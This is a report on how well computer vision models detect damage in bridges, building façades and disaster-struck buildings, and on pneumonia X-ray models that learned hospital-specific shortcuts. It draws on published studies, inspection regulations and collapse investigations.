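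### Tests on unfamiliar images

In *CrackSegFlow*, a network trained on photographs of cracked concrete had an intersection over union (IoU) of 38% on phone photographs of road surfaces. The same kind of network reached 58% when trained on images from the road collection. This 20-point gap probably overstates the loss an agency would see on a new bridge, because concrete differs more from asphalt than one concrete bridge does from another.

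How much the score drops also depends on the network. *Rethinking Efficient Crack Segmentation with Task-Aligned Structural-Directional Modeling* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one network scored 81% on a crack collection after training on it, but 61% after training on another. The paper's own, much smaller network fell only from 81% to 74%. These scores are higher than those in *CrackSegFlow* partly because they apparently average the overlap for cracks with the overlap for the background, which is nearly perfect. IoU figures from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

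Holding back whole bridges from training is a more realistic test. Koizumi, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Training Data Selection Strategies for Automated Concrete Surface Crack Detection*, did this with photographs of real bridge decks, repeatedly training a network on some bridges and testing it on others. They compared two ways of choosing training images. When the images resembled the target bridge in texture, the network came to rely on particular backgrounds, missed cracks and reported cracks that weren't there. Choosing images with a wide variety of backgrounds reduced the misses. An agency training a model for its own bridges might therefore do better to collect varied photographs than to look for close matches.

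A second study from KU Leuven tested how well networks trained on inspectors' photographs work on drone images, using exposed reinforcing bars instead of cracks. In *Dataset review of exposed reinforcement in concrete bridges* (2026), Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen trained small detection networks on 3,553 photographs from the Flemish transport department's inspection records and tested them on 250 drone images of 18 canal bridges. Inspectors tend to photograph damage close up and near the centre of the picture, while the drone images show it smaller and against cluttered backgrounds. The average box drawn around exposed bars covers about 0.13% of a drone image, compared with 1.2% of a training photograph.

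The researchers scored the networks with F2, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Written in terms of counts, this is 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), so each missed defect costs as much as four false calls. The best results were:

| Test images | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dacl10k (bridge inspection photographs) | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.584 |
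| New drone images | 0.536 | 0.498 | 0.505 |
| CODEBRIM (mostly close views of bridge damage) | 0.418 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| S2DS (close-up patches) | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.229 |

The networks did better on the drone images than on two collections of closer views, so how the photographs were taken was not the only factor. Labelling probably had a large effect. The S2DS boxes fit tightly around the bars, whereas many training boxes also include the surrounding broken concrete. Because of this difference, a form of concept shift, a network can put a box in the right place and still fail to match the label. Bartczak and colleagues also found that where several bars lay close together, many predictions were correct for practical purposes but grouped the bars differently from the labels.

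In another respect the scores are too favourable, because the researchers chose the best settings for each collection using its own labels. The best image width was 4,000 pixels for the drone images but 640 for dacl10k. Running the drone images at the size used in training lowered F2 by 0.129. An agency with a new bridge and no labelled images could not tell which size to choose.

Tiling raised recall on the drone images by 0.166 and lowered precision by 0.309. The network found about 66% of the labelled damage instead of 50%, but made 3.4 false calls for each correct one instead of 0.9. F2, which counts a miss as much as four false calls, fell slightly from 0.505 to 0.480. If a miss counted as much as nine false calls, tiling would score higher, at 0.56 against 0.50. An owner worried about falling concrete or rusting bars might well accept the extra false calls to miss less damage, provided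 someone has time to check them.

Bartczak and colleagues' work also gives some support to the result from Japan about varied backgrounds. When they trained only on pictures of bridge undersides, the view most like the drone's, F2 on the drone images fell by 0.146. This is weak evidence because the underside set had only 207 photographs.

### Systems that leave the decision to a person

At Ghent, a reviewer went through the 1,813 places in about four hours, or eight seconds each, and kept 66. Classifying and annotating these took another 15 minutes. The final list included 24 places with exposed bars, 16 with corrosion and 5 with cracks. The team had trained the detector only on exposed bars, but a low operating threshold made it flag other damage too.

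So only about one in 27 of the flagged places was a real defect, but checking them took little more than half a working day. The number of defects the system missed is less certain. The detector's recall was 42% on 18 labelled photographs from the flight, but Bartczak and colleagues had also used those photographs to choose its settings. Because the drone photographed most places several times, the chance of catching a defect at least once was probably higher. The researchers did not compare their list with the bridge's latest inspection report, so the test does not show whether the system could replace any part of a normal inspection.

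Software can also guide inspectors before they examine a bridge. Japan requires a close visual inspection of road bridges every five years. In *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026) propose marking possible cracks on photographs of the deck so that inspectors know where to look first. Inspectors would still measure each crack's width, because the recorded value depends on where they measure it. The researchers gave crack pixels 90% of the weight in the training loss to reduce misses, and deleted marks smaller than 4 mm² to limit clutter.

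They report that the software rarely missed a long, continuous crack in six test images, though they judged this by looking at the marks on the images and did not count the cracks. When they measured recall by pixel, allowing an error of 0.3 mm, it ranged from 53% to 70%. Both findings can be true, since a mark with gaps can still draw an inspector's attention to a crack. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other networks, which scored 83% to 87% for tracing the centre lines of cracks but only 10% to 12% on a strict test of whether the cracks stayed connected.

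Murata and colleagues expect inspectors to spend less time searching the whole deck and more time checking the places the software marked. This could reduce mistakes caused by fatigue, but inspectors might then be less likely to notice a crack that the software missed. Only a trial with working inspectors, which the researchers list as future work, can show which effect is larger. The trial would need to include decks with white mineral deposits, where as few as 34% of the marked pixels were correct.

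State transport departments are at an earlier stage. Michigan's department wanted to sort thousands of poorly described inspection photographs, and Attanayake and colleagues demonstrated a University of Tokyo system that labels the parts of a bridge and detects 18 types of damage. They report IoU figures of 82% to 93% for individual types of bridge part but a mean of 70%, so the figures cannot all come from the same test. They showed the damage detector working on example photographs but did not compare it with inspectors. In earlier work by the Tokyo group, an experienced inspector judged 69% of computer-written descriptions of bridge damage completely correct and another 24% partly correct. Attanayake and colleagues conclude that a person must still check the output, and they recommend pilot projects and standards for the quality of inspectors' photographs.

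## Inspecting the façades and frames of occupied buildings

Many cities require owners of tall buildings to have the façades inspected regularly, mainly to stop pieces of brick, stone or tile from falling on people in the street. Whether the columns, beams and floors can hold the building up is a separate question, and plaster, paving or cladding often hides them.

### What three cities require

New York passed its façade law in 1980, after falling masonry killed a pedestrian. The engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti reviewed the current programme for the city in its *FISP Recommendations Report* (2025). The programme covers buildings of more than six storeys, about 17,000 of the city's one million. The owner must hire an engineer or architect with at least seven years' experience of façade inspection. The inspector looks over the whole façade, often through binoculars, and examines part of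 it by hand from a lift, rope or hanging platform, then files a report that classes the building as safe, safe with a repair programme, or unsafe. The owner of an unsafe building must protect people below, usually with a covered walkway called a sidewalk shed, until contractors finish the repairs.

The hands-on inspection covers only a sample of the wall. RAND Engineering & Architecture's *Can Drones Be Used for FISP Inspections in NYC?* explains that inspectors must examine the wall up close at intervals of no more than 60 feet wherever it faces a public way. An inspector on a rope who can reach 3 feet to each side would touch about a tenth of such a wall. If the wall had five randomly scattered loose patches that were invisible from a distance, the inspector would have a 41% chance of touching at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Using a wider platform improves the odds, as does checking photographs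 for suspicious places before choosing the route.

For decades the law required an inspection every five years. According to the New York Real Estate Journal, Local Law 49 of 2025 changed the interval to between 6 and 12 years, starting October 1, 2026, and moved a new building's first inspection from its fifth year to its eighth. Thornton Tomasetti recommended six years for both the interval and the first inspection. The firm warned that longer gaps raise the risk of missing meaningful changes, and that hidden construction defects commonly begin to show in a building's first several years.

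Singapore requires a façade inspection every seven years for buildings more than 13 metres tall and over 20 years old (Construction Plus Asia, 2021). An engineer or architect with a certificate in façade inspection is responsible for the inspection and may delegate it to an assistant under direct supervision. In draft regulations, the Building and Construction Authority called for photographs of the whole façade and a close-range inspection of at least 10% of it.

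Hong Kong's buildings department selects about 600 buildings a year from the 19,800 that are more than 30 years old, and the owners of those selected must arrange an inspection and repairs. At that rate, reaching every building once would take 33 years. China Daily reported in 2024 that the department had served notices on 7,800 buildings since 2012, and that repairs were not complete at about 45% of them.

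### What drones and software may replace

In a bulletin, the New York City Department of Buildings (2021) allows AI tools as a supplement but states that "Hands-on inspections are still required", so the tools cannot reduce that work. The department takes the same position on drones. Thornton Tomasetti found that drones could do the visual part of an inspection much better than binoculars, which are of little use on buildings above ten storeys. But all the engineers and architects the firm interviewed agreed that drones could not fully replace hands-on access.

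Inspectors need physical access to a wall partly so they can sound it, which means tapping it with a hammer and listening and feeling for hollow places. Some walls have two layers with a gap between them, and inspectors may have to open the wall or insert a thin camera to see inside. Photographs also lose some of what an inspector on a platform can see. For example, a bulging wall photographed straight on may look much like a flat one.

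Singapore's regulations leave more room for new methods. A Building and Construction Authority circular on drone service providers quotes a provision that lets the commissioner approve an equivalent technology for both the visual and the close-range inspection. The provision also sets duties for the responsible engineer or architect who uses such a method without being there in person. In practice, the authority presents drones as an aid to the visual inspection.

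In Hong Kong, the government flies the drones itself. DroneXL (2025) reports that the Buildings Department inspected 157 ageing buildings in 2024 using eight drones and AI that speeds up reporting. The department chooses buildings by risk, including old ones that have not yet received an inspection notice, and can order an owner to investigate or repair. The AI doesn't have to be as good as it would if it were replacing an inspection, because many of these buildings would otherwise wait years for one. A missed defect could still do harm if it led officials to give a building low priority for further inspection.

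### Finding façade damage in photographs and heat images

New York City tried out façade software between March 2024 and August 2025. The city's *Automated Building Façade Inspections* describes a drone survey of a recreation centre that took less than two hours of flying. Software from T2D2 coloured possible cracks yellow and possible efflorescence pink. Efflorescence is a white salt deposit left by drying water, so it can be a sign of damp inside the wall.

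Façades are difficult for crack detectors because they contain many harmless lines. Mortar joints, panel edges, cables and shadows can look like cracks, and a stain can look like damp or rust. Windows reflect other buildings, including any cracks in them. Air conditioners, signs and fire escapes block the camera's view, and water tends to get in around these fittings.

Some surveys also use thermal cameras, which detect infrared radiation to show differences in surface temperature. They can reveal a loose tile that looks normal in a photograph. The air gap behind the tile slows the flow of heat between the tile and the wall, so the tile warms faster than its neighbours in the sun and cools faster after sunset. Damp areas often look cool because evaporation removes heat.

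The method works best for shallow defects. Heat takes roughly *d*²/*α* to travel a distance *d*, where *α* is about one millionth of a square metre per second for brick and concrete. It takes about two minutes to cross a tile 1 cm thick but nearly three hours to reach a gap 10 cm deep, and by then the temperature difference at the surface is much fainter. Shade, wind and recent rain also change the temperature pattern, and at night a loose tile and a damp patch can both look cool. Glass and glazed tiles reflect infrared radiation from their surroundings, and the camera can record this reflection as the wall's temperature.

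An owner would most want to know how often such a system misses damage on a building it was not trained on. In 2025 Thornton Tomasetti found that AI tools were not widely used for façade inspection in New York, and proposed a study to measure the accuracy of drones and computer vision against hands-on inspection. Networks tested on concrete bridges often did worse on unfamiliar images, which is a reason not to assume that a good score on one building will carry over to another. Façades vary even more than bridges, since one street can include brick, stone, terra cotta and glass.

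The meaning of "unsafe" in New York's thousands of inspection reports has changed, a case of concept shift that complicates their use as training labels. The share of filed reports in that class rose from 1% to 15% over four inspection cycles. During that time the city began to require inspectors to class a building as unsafe if its owner had not completed the repairs from the previous cycle, even if nothing was about to fall. A network trained on these labels would partly learn which owners were late with repairs, and its accuracy would change whenever the rule did.

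### The collapse at 1915 Billingsley Terrace

On December 11, 2023, one corner of a six-storey apartment building in the Bronx collapsed from the cellar to the roof. No one was hurt, but more than 100 residents lost their homes, according to the City of New York (2024). The New York City Department of Buildings' *FEU Inspection Report* (2024) found that the collapse began at a brick pier 2 feet 8 inches square that held up the corner. Workers had been cutting bricks out of the pier to replace them, without installing props to carry the load.

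The same engineer had filed the building's last three façade reports. He classed the building as unsafe in 2020 and 2021, citing cracked brick, vertical cracks and damaged mortar, but none of his reports listed the pier as needing repair. His 2023 repair drawings marked the pier for new brick, but they used a standard detail for a wall whose outer layer of brick carries no load from the building. The pier was solid and supported part of every floor and the roof. In City of New York's *City Suspends Inspection Authority For Engineer Due To Conduct* (2023), officials said he had misdiagnosed a structural column as decorative. He later accepted a two-year suspension.

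The department's calculation shows why the mistake mattered. A handbook of the period allowed 250 pounds per square inch, so the pier, with a cross-section of 880 square inches, had a safe load of 220,000 pounds. The actual load was about 232,000 pounds, which the department considered close enough, given the approximations. Each brick removed from a layer reduced the cross-section by 32 square inches and the safe load by 8,000 pounds. Removing six bricks from the same layer would have reduced the safe load to 172,000 pounds, and the actual load was 35% more than that. Safe loads include a margin, so this would not necessarily have caused an immediate collapse, but each brick removed reduced that margin.

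A crack detector could probably have spotted that something was wrong. The owner of a deli in the building filmed the pier on October 29, six weeks before the collapse, and the video shows a vertical crack, bulging brickwork and missing bricks. The building's sidewalk shed might have blocked a drone's view, but software could have analysed a video taken from the pavement.

It is much less clear that a flag would have changed the outcome. The building was already classed as unsafe, and the engineer had marked the pier for repair. Another report of cracked brick would have supported the plan to replace the brick, the work that brought the corner down. The engineer needed to know that the pier carried load. The original 1926 drawings showed this, and the engineer could have requested them from the city's records. Software that located each crack on those drawings might have helped by showing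 that this one was in a pier supporting six floors. An engineer who recognised that would have had six weeks to prop up the pier.

### The collapse of Champlain Towers South

Much of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed on June 24, 2021, killing 98 people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) investigated and concluded that the failure most likely began about three weeks earlier, in the concrete slab that formed the pool deck and the ceiling of the garage below. The slab broke around the top of a garage column, which engineers call a punching shear failure. A second connection failed about two weeks later. The surrounding slab held the deck up until the night of June 24, when the failure spread. As the deck fell, it damaged two joints at the foot of the tower, and the tower collapsed minutes later.

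Residents and other witnesses had seen signs of trouble:

| Time before the tower fell | What people saw |
|---|---|
| About 3 weeks | A long crack in a planter wall on the deck, and a jammed gate with one side slightly lower |
| About 1 week | The gate jammed again, now about an inch out of line, and water running down a garage column |
| 17 to 11 hours | A gap between the planter and the deck |
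| 9 hours | Water dripping through a crack in the garage ceiling, which later poured like a tap |
| 6 minutes | The street-level parking deck collapsing into the garage |

The main causes, however, dated from the building's design and construction. In some places the design provided less than half the strength that the building code of the time required. The builders had also set the upper steel bars about 2 inches below the surface of the concrete instead of ¾ inch, which weakened the slab, and had run too few bars over the columns. Later, planters, sand and paving added weight. Corrosion of the bars probably used up the last of the remaining margin. None of the design and construction errors would have been visible in a photograph of the finished deck. There were some visible signs of corrosion, including leaks and rust stains, but the condition of the steel varied greatly, even along a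 single bar.

NIST calls this the most likely sequence and says details could change before its final report. It ruled out several other suspected causes, including vibration from construction next door.

A crack detector would have had a better chance of giving useful warning here than in the Bronx, because nobody had yet recognised the danger. It could have flagged the crack in the planter wall in early June. But the planter didn't support the building, so the flag would have helped only if someone had then investigated the slab underneath. The planter stood near a connection that NIST later calculated to have one of the lowest safety margins in the deck. An engineer with that calculation would have had good reason to close the deck and evacuate the building, but without it, the crack could easily have been mistaken for a routine masonry repair.

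If warning signs last three weeks and inspections take place every five years, an inspection has about a 1% chance of falling in that period. A façade inspection might not have covered the deck anyway, and New York has a separate group of approved inspectors for parking structures. Fixed cameras or regular photographs by building staff would have been more useful. NIST compared a photograph of the damaged planter with one taken 14 months earlier, which showed no distress, and concluded that significant movement had happened in between. But small movements require careful measurement, and the average error in the drone model of the Ghent bridge was larger than the one-inch drop at the gate.

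### Damage that gives no visible warning

A photograph can show that a surface has cracked, stained or moved, and a series of photographs can show whether the damage is getting worse. Neither can show how much load a column carries or how much steel is inside it. The earlier picture of the Champlain planter accurately showed no damage, but the slab below had been too weak for almost 40 years. A detector that finds no damage in such a picture provides evidence about the surface but only weak evidence about the structure.

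How much a clean image is worth depends on how the material fails. Thornton Tomasetti divides façade failures into four groups by the warning they give:

- Mortar erosion and stepped cracks in brickwork develop slowly and in plain view, so there is usually plenty of time for repairs.
- Water can seep into visible hairline cracks in stone or concrete for years before a piece suddenly breaks off.
- Corroded anchors can let a panel fall with little outward sign, though an inspector who opens the wall can often find the corrosion.
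- A wall panel with missing anchors, or a pane of glass with a manufacturing flaw, can fail with no warning at all.

The firm considered 18 influences on façade materials, such as salt, frost and wind, and judged that seven could make glass fail suddenly, compared with one for mortar. Repeated freezing can also break pieces off terra cotta with almost no warning.

Image analysis is most useful for detecting slow, visible deterioration. Engineers need other evidence to find hidden defects. Ground-penetrating radar can locate steel bars inside concrete, small openings can expose anchors, and the original drawings with a structural calculation can show which parts matter most. Thornton Tomasetti recommends more frequent inspections, including hands-on work, for materials more likely to fail without warning. An owner who used drone images that showed no damage to justify fewer hands-on inspections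 would take the greatest risk with those materials.

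## Judging building damage after earthquakes, storms and fires

After a disaster, officials have hours or days to decide which buildings people may enter. In the United States, engineers and building inspectors usually go door to door and post coloured placards called tags. Computer vision can grade thousands of buildings in the time an inspector needs for a few, but it usually works from overhead images.

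### Green, yellow and red tags

Most local authorities in California follow ATC-20, a procedure from the Applied Technology Council, an engineering organisation. An inspector posts one of three tags:

- **Inspected (green):** the building appears safe for normal use.
- **Restricted use (yellow):** people may enter only within stated limits.
- **Unsafe (red):** the local authority controls all entry.

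SAARC Disaster Management Centre's *ATC 20 Building Safety Evaluation* explains that the green tag reads "Inspected" rather than "Safe" because the inspection may have been minimal. Inspectors examine the whole exterior, then the ground, and go inside only if that seems safe, according to WABO's *WAsafe BSE Module 4* (2024), a Washington State training course. Cal OES's *ATC-20 Rapid Evaluation Safety Assessment Form* lists conditions such as partial collapse, a leaning storey, a building off its foundation and chimneys that could fall. It also has a box for inspectors who saw only the exterior. Under the Applied Technology Council's *ATC-20 Detailed Evaluation Safety Assessment Form*, a severe condition that endangers the whole building justifies a red tag, while a severe but local one may justify a yellow tag. Cal OES's companion form, *ATC 45 Rapid Evaluation*, adds flood hazards such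 as erosion and submerged wiring.

A wrong green tag can let people into a building that an aftershock then brings down. A wrong red tag can keep a family out of a sound home and in a shelter place someone else needs, or close a hospital when injured people need it. A wrong yellow tag can do either kind of harm on a smaller scale, for example by closing the wrong part of a building. Inspectors have good reason to be cautious because a wrong green tag can kill many people at once, but the harm from wrong red tags accumulates when a city has thousands of displaced residents.

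The tagging criteria also account for possible further damage from aftershocks, and a sound building can need a red tag because the one next door might fall on it.

### Grading damage from satellite images

Most research on overhead images uses xBD, a public collection of satellite pictures taken before and after 19 disasters. It contains about 850,000 buildings. For each one, annotators drew an outline on the earlier picture and chose one of four grades:

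| Grade | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burning or structural damage |
| Minor | Missing roof elements, visible cracks, partial burning, or water around the building |
| Major | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, or water or mud around the building |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse, scorching, burial in water or mud, or no building left |

A typical network compares the two pictures and gives each building a grade. These grades describe visible damage and do not correspond to tags. A cracked house could count as "minor" in xBD and still need a red tag if the cracks run through the walls that hold it up.

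The middle grades are the hardest to classify. Researchers usually score each grade with F1, which combines precision and recall, here counting buildings instead of pixels. The first model for the collection, in *xBD* (2019), scored 0.66 for no damage, 0.14 for minor damage and 0.01 for major damage. Models now average about 0.80 across the four grades. Part of the difficulty is in the labels. A flooded house with water on every side fits the descriptions of both minor and major damage. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, note that the boundaries between grades are often ambiguous and hard to label reliably from above. They add that the grade "possibly damaged", which some scales include, records the annotator's uncertainty and not a physical state.

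Some newer models work without a pre-disaster picture, which may be years old or missing. *Damage-TriageFormer* (2026) sorts buildings into five classes of roof and structural damage after wildfires and hurricanes. Its average F1 was 0.62, and its F1 for partial roof damage was 0.47.

### Grading close photographs of concrete

Ground-level photographs can show damage that satellite images can't, such as a cracked column. *Deep learning-based automated damage detection in concrete structures using images from earthquake events* (Türer, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for assessing reinforced-concrete buildings and bridges. It first classifies a photograph as showing the inside or outside of a building, then identifies beams, columns and walls. One detector finds cracks, spalling and exposed steel bars, and another network estimates the damage grade directly. Simple rules then combine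 the results. If steel is exposed, the system grades the damage as heavy. Otherwise, it calculates a weighted score from the damage it has found and uses that to grade the damage as zero, slight or medium.

The training photographs came largely from the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. The researchers tested the system on about 4,100 photographs from each of two 2017 earthquakes, in Pohang, South Korea, and in Mexico City. It correctly graded 74% of the Pohang photographs and 42% of those from Mexico City. The 74% may be somewhat optimistic because the team tried several versions of the system on the Pohang photographs. The researchers attribute the lower Mexico City score to image quality, lighting, more complex scenes and differences between the structures, but they did not test these causes separately.

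At Pohang, F1 was 0.84 for zero damage, 0.38 for slight, 0.13 for medium and 0.64 for heavy. The system was worst at identifying slight and medium damage, where an engineer's decision is hardest. Türer and colleagues report that it came within one grade of the truth for 93% of the Pohang photographs and 79% of the Mexican ones. This measure is lenient on a four-grade scale, because a program that rated every photograph "slight" would be within one grade for all except those of heavy damage.

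The rule about exposed steel would also make the system grade damage as heavy when corrosion had exposed the bars years before the earthquake. A more basic limitation is that the system only grades photographs. To tag a building, someone still has to photograph the right columns, often by going inside, and decide what one badly damaged column means for the rest of the structure.

### Disasters missing from the training data

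The standard xBD test doesn't show how well a model will perform in a new disaster. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) explains that its training and test images are random samples from the same ten disasters, with nine others available for extra training. A good score therefore suggests that a model can label the rest of a city after people have labelled part of it. To estimate performance on a new disaster, researchers have to leave whole disasters out of training.

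Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, did this with a tornado, a volcanic eruption and a wildfire. They also removed the collection's two other tornadoes from training, so that the network had never encountered that type of disaster. They counted major damage and destruction as "damaged" and everything else as "undamaged". They then adapted the network to each event using 400 labelled damaged buildings and many unlabelled ones:

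| Event left out | Correct without adaptation | F1 without adaptation | F1 after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joplin tornado | 71% | 39% | 92% |
| Lower Puna eruption | 78% | 30% | 83% |
| Santa Rosa wildfire | 68% | 41% | 91% |

Without adaptation, the network did about as badly on the wildfire as on the tornado, even though it had trained on other wildfires. The results for the eruption also varied widely between training runs. Adapting the network without labels was unreliable. One such method raised F1 for the eruption to 76% but lowered it for the wildfire to 24%. The local labels helped a lot, but someone has to find 400 damaged buildings before the map is useful, and the adapted scores were measured on other buildings in the same disaster.

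One reason for poor transfer is that models use the neighbourhood as a shortcut. Damage usually comes in clusters, so a model can score well by relying on a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models trained on xBD. All of them missed between a third and half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. The researchers then digitally moved buildings into different surroundings without changing the buildings' own pixels. In disasters other than floods, seven of the models classified 73% to 87% of intact buildings as damaged when they were placed among wrecked ones, and recognised only 11% to 23% of damaged buildings when they were placed in an intact area.

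Isolated damage is common in some earthquakes, because one weak building can collapse while its neighbours stand. In the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes, 43% of the damaged or destroyed buildings had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 10% in the non-flood events of xBD. Three of the models, none trained on that earthquake, graded only 1%, 31% and 32% of the town's 72 destroyed buildings as destroyed. Guo and colleagues then combined each model with two small networks, one that receives only the building and one that they trained with swapped surroundings. This raised the three figures to between 32% and 42%, still less than half.

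### Maps made during real disasters

Human experts still produce most official damage maps by studying satellite images. Microsoft's AI for Good lab has tried to speed this up with a web tool called HASTE. An analyst labels some buildings or areas in the new image, and the tool trains a small model for that scene alone, without relying on examples from past disasters. One round of labelling, training and checking takes an hour or two. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report in *HASTE* that the tool and its predecessors have supported 31 disaster responses since 2023.

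One of the first was the tornado at Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. The lab produced maps for the American Red Cross in under two hours per scene. Measured against damage recorded on the ground, the maps had 86% precision and 80% recall. After the wildfire on Maui that August, satellite images of Lahaina became available at 9 am Pacific time, and the lab delivered its map by 1 pm. It reported 96% precision and 99% recall, but fire damage is unusually easy to see from above. For most responses other than Rolling Fork, the lab checked its maps against a person's reading of the same images, so the checks could not reveal damage that the images did not show.

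After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in satellite images of the Black River area. The lab marked these buildings as unknown, which is much safer than letting them appear undamaged. In Madagascar, it mapped damage in the city of Toamasina twice after a cyclone, using images taken six weeks apart. Many buildings marked as damaged in the first map were marked as undamaged in the second. Robinson and colleagues could not tell how much of this change was due to repairs and how much to disagreement between the two models.

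An independent check of the Microsoft lab's damage map for the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye was less favourable. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) compared that map and one from Google with the condition of 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Each map showed damage at three of the seven damaged facilities, a sensitivity of 43%. Specificity was 94% for Microsoft's map and 97% for Google's.

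Two people judged damage to the hospitals from satellite images, while the Turkish Nephrological Institute supplied data from the ground for the dialysis centres. The first map found all three damaged hospitals but none of the four damaged dialysis centres, and the second found two of the hospitals and one of the centres. Seven damaged buildings are too few for a reliable estimate, but this pattern is what one would expect if some damage was invisible from above. Other errors arose because some outlines merged several buildings. The maps also missed some buildings that had plainly become rubble. Robinson and colleagues say this can happen because their method does not count debris that falls outside a building's original outline.

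Drones provide much finer images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a model used during the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It graded 415 buildings in Florida in about 18 minutes of computing, but its average F1 across the damage classes was 0.55 on four disasters left out of training. The team checked every output by hand before sending it to emergency managers, but had not yet measured how well the grades agreed with inspections on the ground.

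A second paper on the deployment, *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), reports that slow connections delayed the images by about a day, far longer than the computing took. To save time, a field crew sent a reduced-size image of Dekle Beach, with each pixel covering about 25 cm. The researchers judged the model's output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the full-size image, 83% of the grades were different. Building outlines that did not line up with the image changed 39% of the grades. Emergency managers also had trouble with the map files, so the team added lists of street addresses.

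### Damage hidden from above

A weak ground floor can collapse and let the storeys above drop almost straight down. From directly overhead, the roof may still look intact and in nearly the same place, so a model that compares two overhead pictures may miss the collapse. A shorter shadow, an angled photograph or a measurement of the roof's height could reveal it.

A house can also slide off its foundation. Each pixel in xBD covers roughly 30 to 80 cm, so a shift of 20 cm is smaller than one pixel. At İslahiye, the building outlines and the later satellite image were misaligned by up to 5 metres before Guo's team corrected them. An uncorrected error of that size would hide a shift much larger than 20 cm. An inspector on the ground can spot a gap at the base of a wall or a broken gas pipe.

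An undamaged roof can hide cracked columns, broken joints and fallen ceilings, and sharper satellite images would not reveal them. Drones can photograph the outside walls, but to photograph the inside, someone has to enter the building before anyone knows whether it is safe.

### Ordering inspections and clearing buildings

Suppose an earthquake has damaged 1,200 of a city's 10,000 buildings, and a damage map has the sensitivity of 43% and specificity of 94% found in Türkiye. The map would flag 1,044 buildings, of which 516 are damaged. If inspectors visited these first, they would find 43% of the damaged buildings after visiting about a tenth of the city's buildings. If they visited the same number of buildings at random, they would find about 10% of the damaged ones.

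The other 8,956 buildings include 684 damaged ones, or one in 13. People in those damaged buildings would wait longer for an inspector if the city used the map only to set the order of inspections, but they would be allowed back inside if the city used it to clear buildings for re-entry. With the better figures from Rolling Fork, the map would still miss 240 damaged buildings. Not all of them would be unsafe, but the city could not tell from the map which ones were.

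Ordering also makes better use of the models' strengths, since a model whose results mostly reflect the neighbourhood can still help direct teams to the right part of town. When Ramachandran and colleagues used the share of damaged buildings in each small area instead of individual results, the sensitivity of Microsoft's map rose from 43% to 71%, while its specificity fell from 94% to 87%. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used HASTE's results to find badly affected areas and decide where to send help first, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). A low rank can still do serious harm if inspectors or supplies run out before they reach the bottom of the list. A city can reduce that risk by sending some teams to unflagged areas from the start and treating buildings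 under cloud as uninspected.

The best argument for automatic clearance is that waiting is harmful too. People may spend weeks in shelters because there are too few inspectors. Inspectors also make mistakes and sometimes tag a building after seeing only its exterior, and a system that used close photographs might eventually match that kind of inspection. But Türer's system scored lowest on slight and medium damage, where a wrong grade could easily turn a yellow or red tag into a green one. None of these studies compared a model's output with the tags that engineers posted after detailed inspections, so a city has no measured rate of wrong green tags on which to base the decision. Robinson and colleagues describe their maps as aids for setting priorities, not a replacement for checks on the ground.

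## Chest X-ray models that relied on misleading cues

Chest X-rays often include a metal letter marking the patient's left or right side, as well as wires, tubes and a level of contrast typical of one make of machine. A network can use any of these as a shortcut if it accompanies disease in the training images. For example, very sick patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, so a network can predict pneumonia partly by recognising portable images. The damage-mapping models that relied on a building's neighbourhood had a similar problem.

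Shortcuts are hard to detect because they usually improve the test score. Developers normally test a model on images held back from their own collection, where the cue accompanies the disease just as it does in the training images. Three studies from 2018 to 2021 made the problem widely known, and researchers have since found some of the same shortcuts in newer models.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

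*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

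The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. The area under its ROC curve was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), but chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The score of 0.931 was misleading. When Zech and colleagues split the same test images by hospital system, the area under the ROC curve was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. This area measures how often the model gives a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it. In the combined test, about 73% of these pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, so a model can rank them all correctly by recognising only the hospital. Scoring each image only by the prevalence of pneumonia at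 its hospital gave an area of 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal side markers helped, but removing them would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

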